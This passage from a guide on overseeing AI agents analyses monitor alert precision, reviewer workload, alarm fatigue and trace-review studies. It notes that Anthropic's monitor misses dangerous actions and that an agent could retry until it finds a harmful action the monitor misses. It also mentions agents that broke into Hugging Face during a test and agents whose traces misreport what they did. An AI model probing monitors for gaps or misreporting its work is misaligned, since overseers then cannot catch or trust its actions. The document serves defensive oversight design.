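| | Both stages, 1 in 1,000 dangerous | First stage alone, 1 in 1,000 dangerous | Both stages, 1 in 10,000 dangerous |
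|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Dangerous actions flagged | 83 | 93 | 8 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 400 | 8,492 | 400 |
| Total alerts | 483 | 8,585 | 408 |
| Alert precision | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| Reviewer hours | 24 | 429 | 20 |
| Time per dangerous action found | 17 minutes | 4.6 hours | 2.5 hours |

When dangerous actions become ten times rarer, the reviewers' workload hardly falls, because nearly all of it comes from false alarms. They go from spending 24 hours to find 83 dangerous actions to spending 20 hours to find 8.

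The miss rate is the least certain figure. Anthropic tested the monitor on 52 dangerous actions from its employees' sessions, and it missed about nine, or 17%. Even if those 52 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. But Anthropic collected them from cases where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the monitor may miss more of those. The rate also depends on the kind of danger, since the monitor missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

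Uncertainty about the monitor's miss rate matters a great deal for estimating how many dangerous actions get through, but much less for planning the review queue. If 1 in 1,000 actions were dangerous, 19% of alerts would flag dangerous actions if the monitor missed 9% of them, and 15% would if it missed 30%. The false-alarm rate is more certain because it is based on 10,000 real actions. The base rate of dangerous actions matters most, and a team can estimate it only by checking a random sample that includes unflagged actions.

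Anthropic's account of the misses also shows the limits of adjusting a threshold. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

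### Start from the hours available

Two reviewers who each check alerts for six hours a day, at three minutes per alert, can read 240 alerts a day. If they pick at random from the 483 alerts in the first column, they will open about 41 of the 83 dangerous ones on average, compared with fewer than 3 of the 93 if they pick from the 8,585 alerts of the first stage. The team therefore finds far fewer dangerous actions with the more sensitive monitor, despite its higher hit rate.

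An unread alert is a miss, whatever the monitor's hit rate. The useful figure for a manager is the share of dangerous actions that somebody finds in time:

hit rate × share of those alerts read in time × share of those judged correctly

If the two reviewers using both stages judge 90% of dangerous actions correctly, this is 0.83 × 0.50 × 0.90, or about 37%. A dashboard that reports only the 83% leaves out most of the loss. The dashboard should also show the number and age of unopened alerts.

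Swets and colleagues describe a simpler goal that suits a team with fixed hours, which is to catch as many bad items as possible at an acceptable false-alarm rate. The retailer can work out that rate from its staffing. A reviewer with two hours a day for alerts can check 40. The current setting produces 67 a day, while the strict one produces about 24 and leaves her time to read some unflagged conversations. By the cost rule, the current setting was better at this base rate, and paying for another 81 minutes a day to read the other 27 alerts would be worth the money. If the retailer won't pay for that time, it needs a threshold between the two settings.

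The retailer should recalculate as traffic grows, because twice as many conversations at the same threshold produce twice as many alerts. The reviewer may respond by spending 90 seconds on each instead of three minutes. The dashboard would then show an empty queue, though she would probably be making more mistakes.

### Acting on an alert and relying on silence

A reviewer learns different things from a monitor's alerts and from its silence. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer uses *compliance* for acting on an alert and *reliance* for taking no precautions when there is no alert. Lee and See use *reliance* more broadly.

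Ideally, a reviewer's compliance would depend only on alert precision (27% for the retailer), and her reliance only on the share of unflagged conversations that are good (99.8%). False alarms should make her trust alerts less, without changing how much she trusts that unflagged conversations are good.

People do not fully separate compliance from reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge. The students had to press a key whenever they calculated that the gauge was outside its safe range. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers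 told students which kind of mistake to expect.

The third group could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick until an alarm sounded, because for them silence always meant that the gauge was safe. But they steered badly even during silence, with an average error of 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students who had a perfect alarm or none. They seem to have kept checking the gauge. The fourth group had good reason to check it during silence, and their average error was 182, which was not statistically significantly different from the third group's.

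False alarms also slowed the response to real ones. Students who had experienced many false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a correct one, while those with a perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds. Students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds on the same failures. Misses had no such effect, as students whose alarm missed failures responded to its rare alarms in 0.37 seconds.

These students still responded to 93% of the correct alarms, but apparently checked the gauge first, and they wrongly agreed with 35% of the false ones. The effect of repeated false alarms is often called "crying wolf", which suggests that people stop responding, but these students did not. Checking first is sensible when 40 of 72 alarms are real, and the retailer wants its reviewer to do it. However, checking takes her time, and a real problem does harm in the meantime.

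In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) tested alarms that produced both false alarms and misses. Sixty students in four groups looked for a 3 among blurred digits, a task meant to resemble luggage screening. Before each picture, a red or green light predicted whether it contained a 3. For two groups, green was right 90% of the time, but red was right 95% of the time for one group and 75% for the other. The group with the more accurate red light relied on green lights, while the other showed no sign of doing so. In the remaining two groups, changing the accuracy of green did not affect how people responded to red.

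False alarms may be more obvious than misses, but that alone cannot explain the result, because Wiczorek and colleagues showed a light before every picture and told participants after each one whether their answer had been right. They suggest that people may fear misses more and therefore stop relying on silence after any kind of error. Misses also matter when people find out about them. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey that Wiczorek and colleagues cite, a few misses sharply reduced reliance on silence, while it took a larger fall in precision to reduce compliance.

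At 27%, the retailer's alert precision is well below the 75% at which these students ignored the green light. But half of the trials in both experiments contained a real target or failure, and the groups had only about 8 and 15 people, so the experiments don't establish 75% as a boundary for a queue in which one conversation in 50 is bad. The likely danger is that a reviewer annoyed by false alerts rereads unflagged conversations she could safely leave, then has less time for the alerts. It might help to show her separately that "18 of the last 67 alerts were real" and "2 of 933 conversations without an alert were bad". The second figure has to come from a full check or a random sample of unflagged conversations.

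### What doctors do with alerts

Clinicians who get frequent alerts from prescribing software often override them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* puts the rate at up to 90%, and lists low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases among the causes. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding false alerts can become a habit that leads clinicians to overlook true ones, a problem called *alert fatigue* or *alarm fatigue*.

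A high override rate does not prove fatigue, however. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, 83% of the alerts from both stages of Anthropic's monitor are false, and a perfect reviewer would dismiss all of those false alerts. Clinicians may also dismiss an alert that is factually correct. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of the alerts it examined were correct in content but that many were irrelevant to the particular patient. The retailer's monitor could have the same problem if it flagged every conversation in which a customer swore, because most of those accurate flags would give the reviewer nothing to do. She should count an alert as real only if it called for action.

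More specific alerts can have lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%) between 2020 and 2024. The yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40%, with no sign that clinicians were increasingly ignoring the alerts.

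They also overrode alerts much more often when the patient had taken this kind of painkiller before. They overrode 60% of those alerts, while the published counts imply that they overrode only 37 of the other 949, or about 4%. They seem to have used what they knew about the patient instead of dismissing alerts automatically, although past use does not prove that the drug was safe. The retailer could look for similar patterns in its reviewer's dismissals.

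### Give alerts more than two levels

An ordinary alert shows only that a score has passed the threshold, so a conversation just above it looks the same as one far above it. A *likelihood alarm* has several levels, such as "possible" and "probable". Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested these alarms in 1988 by having people steer a target while watching a set of numbers for a signal. Colours or spoken words indicated how likely a signal was. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

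In 2014, Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared a graded alarm with an on-off one while people did two tasks at once. People trusted the graded alarm more, complied with it more and did better on both tasks. When they could also check the underlying data, they judged alarms more accurately with either system, but checking hurt their performance on the other task only with the on-off alarm. These results are encouraging for a reviewer who can open a trace, but they come from laboratory tasks in which targets were far more frequent than they would normally be on a dashboard.

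Grading helps only if the levels differ in how often they are right. Anthropic's two stages could supply two levels, "probable" for actions that both stages flag and "possible" for those that only the first flags. In the example where 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, "probable" would contain 483 actions and be right 17% of the time. "Possible" would contain 8,102 actions, about 10 of them dangerous, or 1 in 780. That is hardly better than choosing from all 100,000 actions at random, so reviewers would soon, and rightly, learn to ignore the "possible" level.

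Hospital data suggest that a weak alert level can fill up in this way. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often alerts at each of three levels led to a prescription being stopped.

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 97% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1% |

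This does not show that a stronger label makes people pay more attention, because the levels covered different kinds of problem and a mandatory alert may leave little room for refusal. But reminders made up 42% of all alerts and stopped very few prescriptions. The retailer should measure the precision of each level and stop interrupting people with alerts from any level that rarely leads to action. It can check a weekly sample of those alerts for important problems.

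### Decide what each alert requires

An alert's priority should depend on harm as well as likelihood, because a 10% chance of leaked bank details matters more than a 60% chance of rudeness. The retailer can set priorities by multiplying the chance that an alert is real by the harm that a quick response could prevent. It should then assign an action and a deadline to each priority level.

| Priority | Example | Response | If nobody responds |
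|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | The agent is sending one customer's details to another | Check within five minutes | Suspend the agent's access to customer records |
| Same day | A refund above the limit in the returns policy | Check before the payment run | Hold the payment |
| Sample | An unusually curt reply | Read 20 a week | No further action |

The last column matters because a correct alert may not lead anyone to act. According to OpenAI's August 2026 report on how its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, on-call staff had investigated an alert two weeks earlier and let the test continue. The company now expects teams to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule is only practical if urgent alerts are rare and fairly precise, because a retailer that suspended its agent after every unexplained alert would soon switch the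 rule off.

Grouping related alerts can also save time, though it does not make the monitor more accurate. If an update makes the agent quote the wrong returns window in 40 conversations, the reviewer needs only one entry, with a count of 40, and one decision. The software may put a different fault in the same group, so she should open a few alerts from each group at random, and any with unusually large sums at stake.

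Some alerts don't need to go to a person. Anthropic's monitor returns a blocked action to the agent, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. The agent usually finds one, so a reviewer doesn't have to spend three minutes on a false alarm. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. Returning alerts to the agent suits actions that the software can block before they do harm, but it would not help a customer who has already received a false promise. An agent could also keep trying until it found a harmful action that the monitor missed, which is partly why Anthropic limits repeated attempts.

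Removing poor alerts is often the simplest remedy. The review that reported the 87% override rate also describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. Staff withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75%. If all the removed alerts were insignificant, precision would have risen from 8% to 32%. Clinicians accepted the new system more readily, but that does not show whether any of the removed alerts had mattered.

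### Borrow the alarm limits of control rooms with care

Oil refineries and chemical plants faced this problem long before AI companies did. Their two best-known guides are EEMUA 191, from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. Both say a message should be an alarm only if an operator must respond to it. They suggest a target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator during normal running, and they count more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. They also advise reserving the highest priority for about 5% of alarms.

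By that target, the retailer's reviewer would receive at most 48 alerts in an eight-hour shift, but she now receives 67. The 483 alerts in the Anthropic example would arrive about once every three minutes around the clock, which is more than three times the target rate for one operator. These limits are useful as a warning that a queue may be too long, but several differences make them unsafe as a standard for an AI dashboard.

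A plant alarm usually reports a measurement, such as a tank above 90% full, and the operator can check it against other instruments. The monitor's alert is a judgement about what a trace means, and a reviewer may have to read the whole trace to check it. If each alert takes 15 minutes to investigate, a reviewer can't keep up with one every ten minutes. A team should set its limit on alerts using the checking time it has measured for its own reviewers.

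A tank may take twenty minutes to overflow, which gives the operator time to act, but an agent can delete a folder in less than a second. Even an immediate response to an alert would come too late, so the software has to block such actions until a person approves them. A curt reply to a customer can wait until the next day for review, because the delay doesn't make it worse.

A plant also has a fairly stable set of sensors, and engineers can work out in advance which alarms a failed pump will trigger. But a company can double its number of agents in a week, and each update can introduce faults that nobody has classified. Unlike a pump, an agent may also respond to being blocked by trying something else, so a single fault can produce a string of different alerts.

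An alarm limit measures the reviewer's workload, not the system's safety. The retailer could meet the target of 48 by raising the threshold, but more bad conversations would then go unseen. To notice this, somebody has to keep reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations. Bad conversations are so rare in that group that someone reading 50 a day could take months to see that the rate had doubled.

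## Give reviewers evidence they can check

A reviewer who opens an alert has to decide whether it is right, but the full record of the agent's actions is often too long to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, about half an hour's reading. The retailer's reviewer has three minutes for each alert, so her dashboard has to offer something shorter, such as the agent's explanation, a summary of its steps or a few pieces of evidence. Some of these help her catch a wrong answer, but others only make the answer more convincing.

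### When an explanation helps

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions like those in American law school admissions tests. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, because when an AI is much more accurate, explanations can raise people's scores just by making them follow its advice more often.

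Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was either the highlighted words behind the AI's verdict on a review or a short argument for its answer to a logic question. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

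The explanations did make people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. For the logic questions, the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. People also liked explanations more than their results justified. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the most popular kind of explanation found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

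The exception was book reviews, where explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot most of the AI's mistakes there without help, and so learned to rely on it less. A persuasive explanation may be less likely to mislead a reviewer who already knows the answer.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations do help when they make an answer easier to check. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. Highlighted words in a review save little effort, since the reader still has to read the review. Their five experiments, with 731 people, used mazes instead, with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong and could show the route behind its answer.

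On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, because following a drawn route stays fairly quick even when finding one is slow. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers paid more. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no measurable effect, but only the most accurate 10% of participants could win it.

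Evidence therefore helps when checking it costs less than doing the task again. A little arithmetic makes this more exact. Suppose that checking an answer takes *c* minutes, doing the task from scratch takes *t* minutes, and a share *p* of the agent's answers is wrong. A reviewer who checks every answer and redoes the wrong ones spends *c* + *p* × *t* minutes on average. This is less than *t* only if

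*c* < (1 − *p*) × *t*

Suppose a returns dispute takes 15 minutes to settle from scratch, and the agent gets one in ten wrong. If checking the agent's answer means reading the whole trace for 14 minutes, the reviewer spends an average of 15.5 minutes per dispute, which is longer than settling it without the agent. If links to the right records cut the check to 1.5 minutes, she spends an average of 3 minutes, which costs the retailer £2.

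She could also accept every answer unread. With the links, checking is worthwhile if a wrong answer costs more than £20 (£2 ÷ 0.1). Without them, the cheapest way to check carefully takes 15 minutes, or £10, so checking is worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs more than £100. The links therefore make many more disputes worth checking. This assumes that her check catches every mistake, which is optimistic.

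*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a similar argument from 29 results in earlier studies. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, and three showed it even when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld's argument is more convincing than their count of studies, because they classified the explanations after the studies had reported their results. One of the five successes also seems to be a trivia quiz that Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed as showing no such gain.

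Some evidence can confirm an answer but not refute it. Drawing a route to the exit proves that a maze can be solved, but a route that hits a wall does not prove that the maze is unsolvable. Similarly, a courier's scan is good evidence that a customer returned a parcel, but a missing scan is much weaker evidence that she did not. A dashboard should therefore distinguish "no record found" from "the record contradicts this".

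### Three studies of agents' traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, run at Microsoft Research, of how people check an agent's trace. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

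In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once using the ordinary trace. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed this, and none of them found the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, where the aquarium is.

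Another participant was ordering pizza. The trace recorded that the agent had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. The line "Refund issued" in the retailer's trace could be wrong in the same way.

Participants found the trace wordy, repetitive, and hard to return to after doing something else. The second study therefore compared three shorter views. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A *citation* view gave the answer and its justification in a paragraph, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether finished answers were right, with the full trace available.

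| View | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, but it also took longest. Its tasks may have been easier, because each view had its own three, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. Each percentage for wrong answers is based on only 23 judgements, and the gap between first and last place is six judgements. On average, participants liked the full trace least, though the eight who ranked the displays for checking put it first.

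For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took people to the relevant step and screenshot, and another link opened the website. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

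| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

*Hedges' g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People seem to have caught errors faster with the new interface, but the interval includes zero, so chance could explain the difference. Accuracy hardly changed, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

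The accuracy result is more disappointing than the percentages suggest. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new interface scored four points higher because nobody using it rejected a right answer, whereas people using the ordinary trace rejected two. People using the new interface were also more confident about the 11 wrong answers they missed.

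Many participants used the browser to do the tasks themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not go to such trouble in everyday work. The green ticks may also have caused some of the misplaced confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed in the trace to have met it. The tick made the agent's claim look more official without adding any evidence for it.

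### Why a sensible process persuades

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Merely seeing evidence on the screen reassured others.

An agent can follow a sensible plan and still get a step wrong. To decide on a refund, the retailer's agent finds the order, looks up the delivery date, compares it with the returns window and calculates the amount. It would follow the same four steps even if it misread the delivery date. Suppose that 90% of the agent's answers are good, and that the plan looks sensible for 95% of good answers and 90% of bad ones. Seeing a sensible plan should then raise the reviewer's estimate that an answer is good from 90% to only 90.5%, though she may feel that she has checked the answer.

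Now suppose she compares the delivery date in the answer with the courier's record, and the two match for 99% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. A match should raise her estimate to about 98%, and a mismatch should lower it to about 10%. A single date can be more useful than a full account of the process because it is much less likely to look right when the answer is wrong.

Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. In the third study, most verified the arithmetic or compared the screenshots with the text, and some missed an error elsewhere. One participant pointed out that the screenshots led people along the agent's own path. Participants could use them to confirm that the agent had read a page correctly, but not to find out whether a better source existed.

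Still, reviewers need some account of what the agent did. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never read the reviews it was supposed to check. People using the specification said they felt lost without the context, and they returned to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation view. A short outline of the steps helps a reviewer navigate the evidence and notice a missing step, but it should not be her main reason for accepting the answer.

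### Errors that pass every check

A *silent defect* is an error that passes every check visible to the reviewer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people deal with such errors in code. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two and visibly failed an automatic check in two. The researchers told participants beforehand that the automatic checks covered only basic functions.

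One task was to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds. The defective code ignored refunds but still passed the automatic check. A person could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a total of zero.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far participants got with their checks in each task.

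| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a silent defect | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the compulsory automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check.)

Most of the failures happened because people didn't know what to test. Laziness explains few of them, since nearly everyone did some extra checking. Many people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work, but neither check would necessarily reveal that refunds were missing. In five tasks, people produced the evidence that exposed the defect but didn't recognize what it meant.

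After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of those checks exposed the defect. Practice may have contributed to the improvement, along with the feedback. Participants' confidence barely changed between rounds.

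The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed the missing refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Average confidence was 4.5 on the refund task and 4.1 on the scheduling task. Skill also made a difference. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. The retailer should therefore prefer a reviewer who knows the returns policy to one who only uses agents every day.

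People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The first figure includes the time spent fixing the defect, so the difference does not prove that slower checking finds more errors.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful briefly. When a silent defect immediately followed a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure renewed people's attention and a single success let it lapse.

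This evidence is a weak basis for a design decision. The two groups had 12 and 6 people, and the tasks differed in difficulty and order. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If their attention had returned to normal after a success, they should have fixed roughly 39% again, not 9%. Chance or differences between the two groups probably explain part of the gap.

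### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

These studies gave people finished answers or short tasks. For a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing whether coding agents could do ordinary research work. They describe three ways of overseeing an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it while it runs and steering it before it starts.

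When scientists audited how an agent had reached a correct result, they found that it had used the wrong method. They had asked it to compare how fast fruit flies walked with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the agent's final numbers fell within the accepted range and it passed the test.

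The same faulty method could have given a badly wrong answer for a different fly, and checking the output would expose the fault only in a case like that. The retailer's agent could make a similar mistake by reading the wrong order for a customer who had bought two coats at the same price. The refund would be correct, and the judge would probably pass it. A reviewer could see the mistake only if the dashboard showed which order the agent had used and linked to it. Occasional audits of apparently good answers are therefore useful, even though most will find nothing wrong.

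The laboratory's example of monitoring shows how little effort a useful check can take. An agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or moving. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines moved together, he would know at a glance that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot let him check the data against what he knew about flies, without having to trust the agent's description of its work.

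But the plot could not reveal every error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The two lines still alternate and the chart looks plausible. The retailer could also plot refunds against returned parcels, since the two should rise and fall together. A sudden gap would be worth investigating, but the plot would look normal if the agent sent the right number of refunds to the wrong customers.

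The scientists did not watch their agents continuously, so this case illustrates what a live display might show but does not test whether people would notice a problem in time. Passi and Singh argue that live monitoring is harder than auditing because the reviewer must understand just as much detail while the agent keeps changing it. They recommend showing a few cues chosen for the task instead of a scrolling log.

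To steer the agent, the team had to decide how much to tell it in advance. Minimal instructions gave the goal, the data and the form of the result, and maximal ones added the intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with minimal instructions, but maximal ones cost more to run. The team also worried that detailed instructions would give the agent the solution, so its success would be weak evidence of its ability.

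The retailer has less reason to worry about that, because it wants correct refunds more than a fair test. If its policy counts 30 days from delivery, it should say so in the agent's instructions, so that the reviewer has one less assumption to check. But nobody can foresee every ambiguity, so the reviewer also needs to see how the agent resolved those the instructions didn't cover.

The fieldwork shows that such errors can look like successes. It does not measure how common the errors are, and all these examples come from a single laboratory.

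### Rules for traces and summaries

The evidence supports several rules for what to show reviewers, but researchers have tested most of them only in combination or not at all.

| Rule | Tested or inferred | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Show the requirements beside the result | Tested in combination | The specification did best of three views, but with different tasks. In the third study, it caught no more errors than the ordinary trace |
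| List the assumptions the agent made | Tested in combination | Participants valued them, and some used them to find errors, but nobody measured their separate effect |
| Show what the agent searched for and did not find | Mostly inferred | The third study's interface marked unknown requirements, and participants in the second study had asked for this |
| Link each claim to its source | Tested in combination | Linked evidence may have sped up error finding, and showing evidence without a verdict helped Google DeepMind's fact-checkers |
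| Say what a passed check does not cover | Inferred | Dissanayake and colleagues suggest it but did not test it |
| Base each tick on a record, not on the agent's account | Inferred | Ticks that followed the agent's account may have increased confidence in wrong answers |

A warning about what a passed check did not test should be specific and appear beside the result. Participants in the silent-defect study knew from the start that the checks covered only basic functions, but still missed most of the defects. With a warning such as "This check did not test refunds", they would have known what to try next.

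Suppose the retailer's agent requests approval for a £240 refund on a coat. Its current summary reads, "I located the order, confirmed that the return is within policy and calculated the refund." The agent could write that about almost any refund, right or wrong, whereas a summary that follows the rules would give the team leader something to check.

| Item | What the team leader sees | What a click opens |
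|---|---|---|
| Returned within 30 days | Met: delivered 3 September, returned 29 September | The courier's record |
| Coat undamaged | Not found: searched the warehouse log by order number, no inspection recorded | The search and its results |
| Refund matches the price paid | Met: £240 | The payment record |
| Assumption | Counted the 30 days from delivery. Counted from purchase on 27 August, the return would be three days late | The returns policy |
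| Automatic check | Passed: the refund does not exceed the price. Earlier refunds not checked | The customer's refund history |

She can now see that she still needs to find out whether anyone inspected the coat and whether the customer has already had a refund, and that the decision depends on how the policy counts the 30 days. Checking each of these takes less time than reading the trace from the beginning. The software should fill in the dates and amounts directly from the courier's and payment provider's records, so that a mistake by the agent shows up as a mismatch.

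The summary needs to be short, because participants in the third study complained about the amount of text and the number of parts they had to learn. The retailer could put contradicted and unknown requirements at the top, followed by the assumptions that would change the decision. Requirements marked as met can go below, but they should stay visible, since reviewers are least likely to look for errors there.

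A checklist can also mislead reviewers by omitting a requirement. If nobody has listed "the item is not excluded from returns", an agent could pass every check after refunding pierced earrings, which the policy excludes. People who know the policy should write the requirements for each common type of request, rather than letting the agent set them case by case. They should add to the list whenever an audit or a complaint reveals a mistake it didn't cover.

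Assumptions are harder to prepare in advance because they depend on what the agent finds as it works. In the Microsoft studies, people wrote the summaries by hand, but the retailer would probably have to use a language model. The model could omit an important assumption or link a claim to the wrong record, so its summaries are another quality signal with an unknown error rate. Before the team leader relies on them, somebody should compare a random sample with the full traces and count the omissions.

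## Decide when a person must approve an action

Even with a good summary, the team leader needs a few minutes to check a £240 refund, and she may have forty requests waiting. Each approval prompt uses some of her attention, so the retailer has to decide which actions justify a prompt. It has four main options.

| Option | When a person decides | What it asks of her | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
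| Approve every action | Before each step | Fresh attention to dozens or hundreds of requests | She stops reading them |
| Approve a plan | Once, before the agent starts | Foreseeing how the steps will turn out | A sensible plan contains a mistake, or the agent departs from it |
| Approve what crosses a boundary | When an action exceeds a limit, such as £200 or a particular folder | Choosing a good limit in advance | The harm happens within the limit |
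| Let a monitor decide and escalate | When the monitor objects | Judging the hardest cases, often with little context | The monitor misses something and nobody sees it |

Most products combine these options. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write rules for it. Wang, Li and Tian argue that no existing option gives strong protection without demanding a lot from the user.

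### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people use approval prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

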